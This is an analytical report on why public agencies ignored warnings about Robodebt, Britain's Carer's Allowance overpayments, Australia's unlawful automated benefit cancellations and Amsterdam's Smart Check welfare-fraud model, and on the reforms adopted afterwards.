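Savings targets explain why DHS did not accept the changes DSS suggested in January 2015. Pressure from superiors helps to explain why individuals went along with this. The NACC thought Golightly had probably told Withnell to deal with the DSS objection, and that he was so worn down by her demands that he chose deceit over confronting her. It rejected this as an excuse.

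The same explanation works less well for Wilson. She did not report to Golightly, and in 2017 she was answering an investigator, not trying to meet a savings target. The NACC listed contributing factors, such as her failure to check what DHS had built and her lack of interest in the problems that led to the investigation. These mostly describe what she failed to do and do not establish why she misled the Ombudsman.

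### How organisations lose warnings

Two older bodies of research describe how organisations can lose warnings without anyone deciding to suppress them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the American space agency NASA. In January 1986 NASA launched the shuttle Challenger although engineers had seen damage to booster rocket seals on earlier flights. A seal failed and all seven crew members died. Vaughan argued that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules. Staff divided the work among specialists and shortened their reports at each level of the hierarchy, so senior managers only partly understood the danger even though nobody was trying to hide it.

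Several warnings about Robodebt went missing without anyone removing them, as would be expected if structural secrecy was operating. DSS messages meant for Ryman in March 2015 arrived late or apparently not at all, and in January 2017 the DHS lawyer who drafted arguments for averaging did not know that a colleague had advised against it. The division of work also made deception easier. Ministers relied on DSS to check the law, and DSS relied on DHS to describe the method, so Withnell could affect a cabinet decision by misleading a few people at DSS.

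Vaughan's idea cannot explain what happened after a warning reached someone who could act on it, as when the barrister Peter Hanks's criticisms reached Campbell in 2017.

The second theory comes from *Organizational Silence* (2000), by the management scholars Elizabeth Wolfe Morrison (no connection to the minister) and Frances Milliken. They argue that employees who know about a problem often say nothing because they have come to share a belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. They trace this belief to managers who fear negative feedback and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to keep decisions to themselves and create few ways for staff to report problems. The article does not test the theory on data.

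Much of the evidence about DHS fits this description. The public service inquiry found that intimidating leaders had made staff feel unable to raise risks, and that colleagues often saw criticism as delaying government policy, SBS reported. Several witnesses also described to the NACC a fear of contradicting Golightly.

Staff such as Colleen Taylor warned in writing more than once, so silence cannot explain why those warnings failed. Colleagues may have kept quiet because they could see how little Taylor achieved, but no inquiry could count the people who noticed the problem and said nothing.

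### Different causes, different remedies

These explanations are compatible. The NACC found that Withnell had deceived DSS, and listed his branch's ignorance of the law, its failure to involve DHS's lawyers properly, a rushed timetable and Golightly's pressure as the main contributing factors. The *Executive summary* of the Australian Public Service Commission's inquiry likewise blamed a fairly small number of people who lacked the "courage and curiosity to challenge assumptions". People may lack curiosity because they do not see a problem, but they may also see one and lack the courage to raise it.

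Each explanation suggests a different change for an organisation to make, and in Robodebt each change would have left part of the problem unsolved.

| Explanation | Remedy it suggests | What the remedy would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate concealment | Penalties for misleading colleagues or investigators, and access to original documents | Ryman and Britton, who believed they were describing the scheme correctly |
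| Ignorance and haste | Independent legal advice before approval, and time to obtain it | Advice based on an incomplete description of the scheme |
| Savings targets and pressure | Outside checks on savings estimates, and limits on one manager's control | Wilson's replies to the Ombudsman |
| Structural secrecy | Sending warnings in full to everyone responsible for the decision | Campbell's response to criticism she had already received |
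| Organisational silence | Safe ways for staff to object, with a duty to reply | Legal objections that DHS received and set aside |

The NACC thought the surest safeguard was a formal written opinion from an independent lawyer, attached to the proposal that ministers receive, confirming that the measure was lawful. Requiring one would very likely have stopped Robodebt in 2015, but only if the lawyer had known about the averaging, and DHS had by then removed any mention of it from the proposal.

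## 2018 to 2026: later warnings in Britain, Australia and Amsterdam

By 2023 governments could read detailed accounts of how Australian and Dutch officials had failed to act on warnings about their welfare systems. In Britain, a staff member had by then spent years telling the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that it was letting carers run up avoidable debts. In Australia, a computer system involving the same agency as Robodebt was unlawfully cancelling job seekers' payments. Amsterdam was testing a model for detecting welfare fraud, which it later abandoned. The questions in each case are what the warning was, who received it, how long they took to act and why they finally did.

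### British carers and the earnings limit

DWP pays Carer's Allowance to people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week. Carers may also have a job, as long as they earn no more than a weekly limit. In 2024-25, the allowance was £81.90 a week and the limit was £151 after tax and certain expenses, according to *Carer's Allowance* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Anyone who earned even a penny over the limit lost the whole allowance for that week.

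Suppose a carer earned £1 too much every week for a year without realising it. They would have earned an extra £52 but owed DWP 52 × £81.90 = £4,258.80. If DWP had told them after four weeks, they would have owed £327.60. The size of the debt depended largely on how soon somebody noticed. DWP was often able to notice, because the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, sent it wage data from employers.

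Enrico La Rocca, a civil servant in the Carer's Allowance unit in Preston, warned that DWP was failing to act. *Something has gone very wrong*, a Guardian article copied by News Sniffer, describes a memo La Rocca sent to DWP's most senior official, the permanent secretary, after he visited the office. La Rocca included 80 anonymised cases to show that years of poor administration had wasted millions of pounds and caused carers hardship. He wrote that he had raised the issue "many times with management up to directorate level".

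The National Audit Office's *Investigation into overpayments of Carer's Allowance* (2019) describes an unnamed whistleblower, presumably La Rocca, who had raised problems with senior managers since 2010 and first complained to the permanent secretary in February 2016. DWP responded by asking its internal auditors to examine how it used the wage data. In 2017 and 2019 the auditors reported that DWP's controls for Carer's Allowance provided only limited assurance. DWP also told the whistleblower that it did not intend to correspond further about the complaint. In August 2018 the whistleblower complained again, to a new permanent secretary.

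The complaint was well founded. Between 2016 and 2018, DWP's software flagged an average of 3,220 cases a month that were worth investigating, and managers asked a team of about eight people to investigate 380 of them. In 2017 DWP added a second system, which flagged another 5,170 a month. Managers told staff to investigate all of these but did not provide enough people, and by July 2018 there was a backlog of 13,000. The internal auditors found that, with enough staff, DWP would have stopped the overpayments earlier for about two-thirds of carers who owed more than £2,500 for misreported earnings.

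Unlike Colleen Taylor's warning at DHS, this one came with dozens of examples, reached the top of the department within days, and led to audits that supported it. DWP still did not assign enough staff to the work.

### Why DWP checked only half of the alerts

In September 2018 DWP introduced a better system, which produced an alert whenever the tax authority's data showed a carer earning over the limit. In May 2019 the permanent secretary told parliament's Work and Pensions Committee that the system would "give that alert straight away". *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025), led for the government by the disability policy expert Liz Sayce, quotes this promise and examines what happened afterwards.

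The alerts arrived promptly, but staff had to check them by hand. Some carers had already reported their new earnings, and others had expenses that brought them back under the limit. From 2020-21 to 2023-24, staff checked only about half of the alerts.

DWP had planned to process only 50 per cent of the alerts. Its fraud and debt division had approved a business case for enough staff to do that, and the Treasury then signed it off. The aim was to save money by preventing and recovering overpayments, and processing half of the alerts was enough to meet the savings target. In late 2024, the National Audit Office reported that DWP expected to exceed its target of £139 million by the end of 2025-26. According to Sayce, the officials responsible for Carer's Allowance policy had little involvement in the business case, which did not consider the effect on carers.

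Software ranked the alerts for staff by how likely they were to change someone's award. It used only the type of alert and how often the person received wages, and ignored how far the person had exceeded the limit. Unopened alerts expired after 187 days, but a new alert about the same person restarted that period, and Sayce heard of one that had waited for more than five years. When staff opened an alert, they reviewed the carer's earnings as far back as 2019, so a single payslip could lead to a debt covering several years.

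The ranking may not have put the most productive alerts first. In 2024-25, staff processed 76 per cent of alerts and detected or prevented an overpayment in 29 per cent of the cases they investigated. The year before, when they processed about half of alerts, the figure was 30 per cent. If the software had put the best alerts first, checking more alerts should have lowered the success rate noticeably.

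In 2022-23 DWP staff investigated 50,000 cases, or 47 per cent of those available, and detected or prevented an overpayment in 12,600. If overpayments were equally common in the 56,000 or so cases they didn't investigate, about 14,000 of those cases involved one. Staff may have caught some of these later, when the debts were larger.

DWP could defend its approach. Carers had a legal duty to report changes in their earnings, and the department regarded the alerts as a backup. Staff found nothing in three-quarters of the cases they investigated in 2022-23. The average new overpayment also fell, from £1,471 in 2019-20 to £988 in 2023-24. But total outstanding debt rose from £150.2 million to £251.7 million in the five years to 2023-24. Between 2019 and 2024, DWP detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five carers who worked while claiming the allowance, a rate high enough to suggest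 that the carers did not understand the rules.

Some journalists compared the case to the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers. Sayce rejected the comparison because she found no evidence that the wage data were wrong. She based her case for cancelling debts on what DWP did with the data, and did not think that its delay was, by itself, a reason to cancel a debt.

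### Averaging that the law allowed

DWP refused to average carers' fluctuating earnings, although regulations from 1996 allow it. If a carer's work follows a recognisable cycle, the average covers one full cycle; otherwise it covers five weeks, or another period that gives a more accurate result. Under Robodebt, DHS averaged income where the law did not allow it. DHS had only a yearly total, whereas DWP could use records of individual wage payments.

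In 2025-26, the limit was £196 and the allowance £83.30. A carer who worked longer shifts every second week might earn £250 one week and £100 the next.

- Averaged over the two-week cycle, they earn (£250 + £100) ÷ 2 = £175 a week, which is under the limit, so they owe nothing.
- Assessed week by week, they exceed the limit in 26 weeks of the year and owe 26 × £83.30 = £2,165.80.

The regulations say that officials "may" average, so carers could not be certain of the first result. In March 2020, DWP issued internal guidance that made averaging almost impossible. Staff told Sayce that they had never had a case that met the conditions, or saw one only "once in a blue moon". Some decision-makers had raised concerns before the guidance took effect. Sayce could not establish why DWP had introduced it, and apparently nobody had tested it or involved the department's policy and legal teams more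 widely. At DHS, too, the branch pursuing overpayments had interpreted the law largely by itself.

DWP did not publish the new guidance. Its website still told carers that DWP might average their earnings, and many assumed this meant over a year. Advice charities continued to rely on the published rules. When staff found that a carer had exceeded the limit in particular weeks, they often added a £50 penalty for negligence. In 2024-25, 46 per cent of all the negligence penalties DWP issued went to people on Carer's Allowance. Sayce later told the Work and Pensions Committee that somebody at DWP should have noticed this figure and asked what was going on.

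Tribunals gave DWP another reason to reconsider. It had interpreted a ruling in a 2012 case to mean that officials could average expected earnings but not past ones. In 2023 a judge in the Upper Tribunal, whose decisions bind officials in similar cases, held that the law did not necessarily prevent them from averaging past earnings. Sayce found that DWP had not appealed some defeats in the lower tribunal because it might lose again in the Upper Tribunal. DHS had likewise never appealed Terry Carney's rulings.

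The government has since accepted that the problem began earlier than Sayce thought. DWP's *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* says that the guidance on averaging misrepresented the law from 2015 until the summer of 2025.

### What made DWP act

The National Audit Office and the Work and Pensions Committee published critical reports in 2019. DWP rewrote some letters to carers and told the committee that it had put enough resources into the new alert system. In evidence to the committee, Sayce said that DWP had no overall plan for carrying out the committee's recommendations and nobody senior tracking them (*Carers benefits beyond the Sayce Review*, 2026). When she asked for the four internal audit reports written between 2016 and 2024, DWP could supply only two. She obtained the others through the National Audit Office.

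Pressure returned in 2024. Carers had begun to find each other and speak publicly, and The Guardian investigated the debts. The committee held new hearings in the spring, and the permanent secretary asked auditors to find out why staff investigated only half of the alerts. In October the new government announced a review, which the Centre for Care's *The Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) describes as following from The Guardian's journalism. That autumn's budget provided money to check every alert, more than eight years after the first complaint to a permanent secretary.

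Ministers published Sayce's report in November 2025 and accepted 38 of her 40 recommendations at least in part. In April 2026 DWP began reassessing decisions that the faulty guidance might have affected. According to the UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026), a ministerial statement, DWP expected to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. The government set aside £75 million over three financial years. DWP may no longer have the records for some older cases, because data protection law required it to delete them. These carers will have to come forward themselves, using an online form that DWP planned to open in late 2026.

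Accepting the warning did not immediately change what staff did. In February 2026 the minister responsible, Stephen Timms, confirmed that DWP would continue recovering debts during the reassessment, as Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026) records. In *Carers Allowance* (2026), a letter to Timms that March, the Work and Pensions Committee objected that DWP was still sending carers demands based on the discredited guidance. The committee's chair, Debbie Abrahams, asked whether he had compared the cost of pausing with the cost of issuing demands that DWP might later have to cancel. Timms argued that DWP had to balance fairness to carers against its duty to taxpayers. A pause would also have delayed the recovery of valid debts, but DWP could have collected those later.

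A senior official had also published a blog post that appeared to blame carers for the overpayments. Ministers and the permanent secretary disowned it. Sayce told the committee that she had found some officials who wanted to improve the system, but also "forces of resistance". Asked in October 2026 about carers who were still waiting for a decision, Timms said that in most cases they did not need to do anything (UK Parliament, *Carer's Allowance*, 2026).

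### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

In Australia, job seekers on benefits have to attend appointments and apply for jobs. The Targeted Compliance Framework enforces these obligations. People who miss them collect demerit points, and those with enough points enter a "penalty zone", where their payments can be reduced or cancelled. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) and Services Australia, the renamed DHS, share responsibility for the framework.

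In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the agencies had cancelled payments unlawfully. He counted 964 automatic cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024, according to *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025), an article in the left-wing newspaper Green Left. The subtitle of his *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* gives the cause as "when the law is changed but the system isn't". Parliament had changed the rules, but the agencies kept running a system that did not comply with them.

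The number is tiny compared with Robodebt's, but each decision ended a person's benefit. Anderson thought the effects on vulnerable people might have been "catastrophic", according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*.

The dates show some improvement on Robodebt:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | First of the 964 unlawful cancellations |
| July 2023 | The Royal Commission reports on Robodebt |
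| July 2024 | Last of the 964 cancellations |
| 24 September 2024 | The agencies pause cancellations under another section of the law, which had affected 45 people |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman's office on the potentially unlawful decisions |
| 6 December 2024 | The Australian Council of Social Service raises similar concerns with the office |
| 4 February 2025 | The Ombudsman announces an investigation |
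| 6 August 2025 | The Ombudsman publishes his first report, and DEWR accepts all of its recommendations |

DEWR therefore knew of a possible legal problem by November 2024 at the latest, and probably some months earlier. Its staff briefed the Ombudsman before he had begun an investigation, whereas in 2017 DSS had concealed its legal advice from the same office when directly asked for it. About eight months after the briefing, Anderson ruled on whether the decisions were lawful, a question his predecessor had avoided. *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, an article in the trade publication IDM, reported that DEWR had promised not to resume automated cancellations until its systems complied with the law.

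The record on prevention is much worse. The unlawful decisions began when Robodebt was already a national scandal and continued for a year after the Royal Commission had explained how an automated system could break social security law unnoticed. Services Australia was involved in both Robodebt and the later decisions. In 2022 parliament also required DEWR to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated decisions. More than three years later the department had not done so, and InnovationAus noted that the Ombudsman's report was the first public disclosure of this.

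The case is mixed evidence on the reforms that followed Robodebt. They may have made officials quicker to admit a problem, although the memory of the scandal alone could have had the same effect. They did not lead either agency to check in time whether its existing systems still matched the law. A team could have done this in 2022 by comparing the amended text with the software's rule for each automated decision that the new legislation affected.

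The agencies were also slow to repair the harm. Anderson examined their efforts in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published that December. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, titled its response *Vague and incoherent*, after his description of the plan for people whose payments the agencies had cancelled. DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

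### Amsterdam's Smart Check

From 2021 Amsterdam tried to build a fraud detection model that would avoid the discrimination of earlier Dutch systems. The model, called Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), selected new applications for social assistance that seemed to need further investigation, but it did not decide whether someone received money. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms that government bodies use, the city trained the model on historical data, the model used 15 data points about each application, and an employee checked the applications it selected.

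If officials had been more suspicious of some groups, a model trained on their past cases could learn the same bias. This could happen even if the model was not given an applicant's nationality or sex, because other data may be associated with both. The city therefore tested the model for bias before using it. According to the Pulitzer Center, which supported a reporting project on Smart Check, the tests revealed bias and the city revised the model.

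The revision involved reweighting, or making some training examples count for more and others for less. This can reduce an unfair difference between two groups, but it changes how the model treats everyone, so new differences can appear elsewhere. That seems to have happened in Amsterdam. Mark's blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the first version was biased against migrants and men, and the revised one against Dutch nationals and women. Mark is a futurist and public speaker, so the post is a weak source for the details, but the Pulitzer Center confirms that bias against women remained in the pilot.

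The pilot ran on real applications from April to August 2023. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam lists its goals as detecting more unlawful applications, wrongly flagging fewer honest applicants, reducing bias, and making decisions easier to explain. In an evaluation at the end of the year, the city found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The city could not determine from its bias analysis whether the model had a discriminatory effect.

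The reporters' account is more definite than the city's, but both could be based on the same results. In a hypothetical pilot with 100 honest applicants of each sex, the model might wrongly flag 30 of the women and 22 of the men. Even if it treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same percentages, it would happen less than one time in 10,000. A short pilot can therefore show a worrying difference without establishing that the model caused it.

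People close to the project disagreed about whether more work could have saved it. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, was enthusiastic about making the process more efficient and less biased. Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences whom the city had asked for advice, saw "very fundamental [and] unfixable problems" in using the model on real people, according to the Pulitzer Center.

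The city scrapped the model. This was a successful response to early evidence of harm, though *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) presented it as a failure that raised doubts about whether such programs can ever be fair. If the evaluation was right about false positives, however, scrapping the model exposed more honest applicants to investigation under the old method, which may have had its own biases. The city at least had a comparison of the two methods when it decided.

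### Why Amsterdam could stop

| | Carer's Allowance | Targeted Compliance Framework | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main warning | Staff were not checking evidence of growing debts | Automated cancellations were potentially unlawful | Tests showed signs of bias, and an outside expert objected |
| Who received it | Managers from 2010, the permanent secretary from 2016 | DEWR, whose staff told the Ombudsman in November 2024 | The city's project team |
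| How long the problem lasted | More than eight years after the 2016 complaint | More than two years | A five-month pilot |
| What prompted action | Carers, journalists and parliament | The cancellations ended before the Ombudsman investigated | The results of the pilot |

Amsterdam's pilot had an end date, after which the city had to decide whether to continue. Reducing bias was one of the model's stated goals, so even an inconclusive result on bias counted against it. The DWP and DEWR systems had no such date and kept running unless someone intervened, so the people who doubted them had to prove that something was wrong.

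The organisations also measured different things. None of Amsterdam's published goals was a monetary target, and two, on false positives and bias, concerned harm to applicants. DWP's main measure was savings, and it was meeting its target, so a manager looking at the savings would have seen no sign of trouble with the alert system. DWP did not routinely analyse why carers were going over the limit.

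Amsterdam also had an easier decision. Nobody's income depended on Smart Check, and the city could return to its previous method the next day. To correct its problem, DWP needed more staff and the Treasury's approval, and it had to keep paying Carer's Allowance to about 900,000 people in the meantime. If Amsterdam had used the model for five years and dismissed the investigators who did the work before, it might have reacted to the same test results more like DWP. Its decision therefore does not prove that its officials were more willing to hear bad news. The difference is also a reason to test a system while it is still easy to abandon.

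### The warnings that nobody investigates

Any comparison of known cases is biased toward disasters, because those are the cases governments hold inquiries into. When an official reports a fault and a manager corrects it the same week, nobody takes sworn testimony or publishes the emails. The Pulitzer Center acknowledged this when it explained its interest in Amsterdam, saying that earlier reporting had covered the worst uses of welfare algorithms.

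The effect can be large. Suppose officials receive 100 serious warnings, act on 80 and ignore 20. Journalists and inquiries later examine ten of the ignored warnings and one that officials acted on. Their reports would show that officials ignored ten of 11 warnings, or 91 per cent, when the true figure was 20 per cent. Some ignored warnings never come to light, which has the opposite effect, but a warning that officials acted on is much less likely to attract an inquiry.

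The same problem makes it hard to explain why organisations ignore warnings. Savings targets played a part in both Robodebt and the Carer's Allowance debts, but these two cases don't establish that such targets cause this. Many public programmes have savings targets, probably including some whose managers responded well to warnings. To measure the effect of targets, a researcher would need to compare how often managers act on warnings in programmes with and without them.

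The published emails are still good evidence of how a particular warning failed, including who deleted a paragraph or declined to ask a lawyer, but they cannot show how often warnings fail. An agency could find out by recording every serious warning its staff raise over a year, before anyone knows which will prove correct, and following up on all of them.

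## 2023 to 2026: rules meant to make institutions act on warnings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, many of them about how departments take legal advice, respond to staff and answer investigators. After the NACC reported in March 2026, ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek put the number at 56 in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* and said the government had accepted all of them, at least in principle. They seem to have left out the one unnumbered recommendation, which would have ended the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents under freedom-of-information law. Carney (2026) writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the government rejected it.

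Ministers reported quick progress on the rest. In *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*, Dreyfus, Gallagher and Shorten counted 28 as fully implemented within a year of the government's November 2023 response. According to the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*, Services Australia had implemented 25 of the 26 it was leading, with 11 awaiting final assurance by an independent body. But BTW Media cautioned that "implemented" means only that officials have completed an action as the government defined it, and doesn't prove the new control would work under pressure.

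Officials have had few chances to use the new rules in a crisis, so most of the evidence comes from asking what each rule would have changed in Robodebt. This method favours the rules, because they were written with Robodebt in mind. Carney, the former tribunal member whose rulings DHS never appealed, also tested them against hypothetical schemes that differ from Robodebt, and was less reassured.

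### Legal advice in cabinet proposals

Four recommendations address the failure of March 2015, when ministers approved a measure without seeing the legal objection to it:

- 15.1: every NPP should state whether the measure needs new law to be lawful, separately from whether the spending needs new law.
- 15.2: any legal advice on that question should go with the NPP to cabinet ministers and other agencies.
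- 15.3: where there is such advice, the NPP should state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed it and agrees.
- 15.4: the checklist should make clear who gave what advice, and about which legal risk.

Recommendation 15.5 requires the departments to document the assumptions behind the savings estimates. Had this rule applied in 2015, DHS would have had to explain how it could review far more cases than its staff could investigate by hand, which would have been difficult without mentioning averaging.

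In February 2026 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that all five were in place. However, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) shows that the government accepted recommendation 15.2 only in principle. Cabinet now receives summaries of legal issues because the government thought these would help ministers more than complete legal opinions.

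This is a reasonable argument, since the cabinet committee had 51 proposals from one portfolio and relied on summaries anyway. But officials greatly weakened the DSS objection when they shortened it in January 2015, and the same could happen again if policy officials write the new summaries. The lawyer who gave the advice could write the summary instead, or at least sign it.

The government also made a useful addition to 15.1 that requires a department to say so if it has been unable to determine whether it needs new law. That would have been a more accurate answer in early March 2015 than the "no" in DHS's checklist, because DSS was still unsure whether matched data could serve as the main evidence of someone's income.

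### Would independent advice have stopped Robodebt?

The NACC concluded that if DHS had sought competent independent legal advice before the proposal went to cabinet, ministers would very likely have approved it only with a change to the law, "if at all". The departments' experience with lawyers makes that conclusion less certain.

| Legal advice | From outside the two departments? | Why it did not stop the scheme |
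|---|---|---|
| DSS lawyers, December 2014 | No | The cabinet committee never saw it |
| Australian Government Solicitor, March 2015 | Yes | It dealt with the power to spend money, not the calculation of debts |
| DSS lawyers, March 2015 | No | They worked mainly from papers that no longer explained averaging |
| Clayton Utz, August 2018 | Yes | DSS left it in draft |
| Australian Government Solicitor, March 2019 | Yes | DHS sought another opinion and kept averaging in the meantime |

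DHS had an independent opinion 19 days before the cabinet committee met, but it made no difference because the lawyers had answered a different question. Although they were not independent, the department's own staff identified the right problem in their December 2014 opinion. Independence therefore mattered less than whether the lawyer knew how DHS would calculate the debts and whether ministers saw the lawyer's advice.

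The NACC's preferred safeguard, a formal opinion attached to the proposal, covers most of this. But the NACC then decided that the Royal Commission's recommendations were sufficient, describing 15.1 to 15.5 as including requirements to obtain independent advice. As worded, these recommendations do not require a department to consult a lawyer. Recommendations 15.2 and 15.3 apply only where advice already exists, so a department can avoid them by not seeking advice.

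Officials could also ask a narrow question, as Ryman did in January 2015, or describe the measure vaguely. Attaching a worked example of one person's debt calculation to both the request for advice and the cabinet proposal could help prevent this. A lawyer or minister would almost certainly notice the averaging if the example showed the department dividing a yearly wage by 26.

### A deadline for draft advice

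Recommendations 19.5 and 19.6 are meant to stop officials from shelving an unwelcome legal opinion as a draft. Within three months of receiving a draft opinion, the department should either have the lawyers finalise it or record why it decided not to.

DSS received the Clayton Utz draft on 14 August 2018, so the deadline would have been 14 November. Officials would then have had to finalise an opinion that the scheme was unlawful, or sign a document explaining why they hadn't. DHS in fact continued averaging for another year. The rule might not have forced DSS to act on the opinion, but there would have been a record of who decided to leave it unfinished.

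DSS issued guidance on draft legal advice in November 2022, while the Royal Commission was still hearing witnesses. In May 2023 the Attorney-General's Department told the heads of legal services across the public service that they must not disregard legal advice just because it was a draft, or leave it unfinished because it was unwelcome. Lawyers at Services Australia must now put a note on file if they cannot practicably finalise a draft.

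The Australian Government update describes these rules without mentioning the three-month limit. The DSS guidance instead requires lawyers to finalise external advice as soon as practicable. This is significantly weaker, because an official can always claim to be still considering a draft. With a fixed date, an auditor could count the overdue drafts without judging their legal arguments.

A deadline for written advice may also encourage people to take advice by telephone, or not at all. Golightly put off seeking outside advice in 2017, and Leon had officials brief the minister orally in 2019. Recommendation 23.8 calls for standards on documenting important decisions and discussions. These would reduce this risk if officials followed them even in the conversations they least want recorded.

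### When a department keeps losing

DHS treated each tribunal defeat as a mistake in one person's file. Recommendations 20.1 and 20.3 call for Services Australia and DSS to identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and report them to senior officials, including the DSS secretary. Recommendation 20.2 calls for training the lawyers who handle these decisions, and 20.4 calls for the tribunal to publish the important ones.

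Parliament went further when it replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2024. The leaders of the new Administrative Review Tribunal can refer a systemic problem to a department head, a minister or the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors the review system. The agency then has three months to report to the council on what it has done. The tribunal also has a panel for significant cases, and other members must take the panel's rulings into account.

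The first referral, in December 2024, concerned income apportionment, a practice related to averaging that Services Australia later had to correct. Carney thought the tribunal had identified the problem promptly, and officials suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably quickly after an adverse ruling that year. But the council declined to hold an inquiry, and the law does not guarantee that an agency will correct a problem after the council reports on it.

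The larger weakness is that few people appeal. Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. The Royal Commission counted 545 cases, or about one in 1,460 of Carney's total of 794,000 debts. At either rate, an agency could issue more than a thousand wrong debts before a tribunal member saw one. The unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework did not come to light through the tribunal.

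DHS would also have struggled to count how many cases it lost when it relied on averaging, because it had not labelled debts by how it calculated them. The Royal Commission could identify the averaged debts only after staff searched files for suspiciously steady earnings. An escalation system needs those labels from the start. With them, a manager could have seen within months that the department was losing most of its averaging cases.

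An agency can limit such evidence by discouraging appeals. According to Carney, DHS often avoided making the formal decision a person needed before going to the tribunal. He thinks the reforms have ended the tactics DHS used to avoid scrutiny, but people must still complete an internal review first, which can take more than 49 days. An agency could also recalculate a debt just before a hearing, as DHS did after Masterton went to court.

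### A duty to assist the Ombudsman

The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation depended on what DHS and DSS chose to disclose. Recommendation 21.1 was to legally require department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and 21.2 was to strengthen the Ombudsman's powers to obtain information. Parliament has enacted both. The law began on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. Fellows's *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25* notes that it went beyond the recommendations in some respects. Wong's *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat* reports that a person who withholds reasonable facilities and assistance may commit an offence.

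The duty might have helped the officials who wanted to answer honestly. In February 2017, Hurman and Pulford had agreed that DSS should send the 2014 legal advice, but someone more senior had it removed. A junior official with a personal duty to assist would have had stronger grounds for objecting. The duty seems less likely to deter someone already willing to mislead an investigator.

It would also not have made the acting Ombudsman ask an independent lawyer whether averaging was lawful, or use the formal powers he already had. The best example of openness since then came before the law, when DEWR staff briefed the Ombudsman in November 2024 about possibly unlawful cancellations.

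The government improved another recommendation. The Royal Commission had wanted each department's legal division to oversee its replies to the Ombudsman (21.3). DHS's legal division had selected the documents to disclose in 2017 and privately called the arguments for averaging weak. The government instead decided that people and divisions directly involved in a matter should not lead or oversee the reply. That rule would probably have excluded Serena Wilson, who had negotiated with DHS over the proposal in 2015.

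### Auditing automated decisions

Both departments' accounts of Robodebt came largely from people who had designed or approved it. In Recommendation 17.2, the Royal Commission called on the government to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical design and fairness. Recommendation 17.1 proposed a consistent legal framework under which agencies would explain their systems in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

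The government accepted both recommendations, but by late 2026 it had created neither the framework nor the audit body. It published a consultation paper in November 2024. In 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September the independent member Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill to implement both, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported.

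Agencies disclose little about their use of automation. iTnews reported that in January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published research on the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Four agencies disclosed that they automate decisions, and another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None had published a policy on its use. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make certain significant decisions, but Carney points out that they need not explain how the programs work.

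Automation is still expanding. Since November 2025, software has determined how much support older Australians qualify for, and the staff who assess them have been unable to override it. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review of these decisions. The Ombudsman is investigating complaints about the tool. A 2026 bill on the disability insurance scheme would allow computers to make decisions that involve judgement, and Santow and Sacher (2026) argued that it had too few safeguards.

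An auditor with access to DHS's files could have found the 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts, or repeated it. But an auditor responsible only for automated decisions might not have been allowed to examine those debts. In July 2015 DHS staff were applying the averaging rule by hand, and Carney thinks it was a stretch to call even the online version automated decision-making. An agency could also avoid such an auditor by having an employee click "approve" on each decision. Defining the auditor's powers by the number of people affected would be safer.

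| Safeguard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal advice in cabinet proposals | Cabinet procedures |
| Finalising draft advice | Guidance to government lawyers |
| Referral of systemic problems by the tribunal | Act of Parliament |
| Duty to assist the Ombudsman | Act of Parliament |
| Framework and audit body for automated decisions | Not yet in place |

A government can change its own procedures and guidance without Parliament's approval, so the safeguards most relevant to stopping an unlawful scheme before it starts are also the easiest to remove.

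### Feedback from staff

Under recommendation 13.1, Services Australia should consult frontline staff while designing a programme, and under 13.2 it should give them better ways to raise problems afterwards. The government recorded both as implemented by November 2024.

Colleen Taylor's experience is a useful test of these rules. She had many channels for her warnings, from a help desk to the secretary, but nobody had to decide whether she was right. Recommendation 13.2 says managers should have processes to "review and respond to staff feedback". In its response, the government committed to ensuring that agencies gather feedback, but did not mention replying to it.

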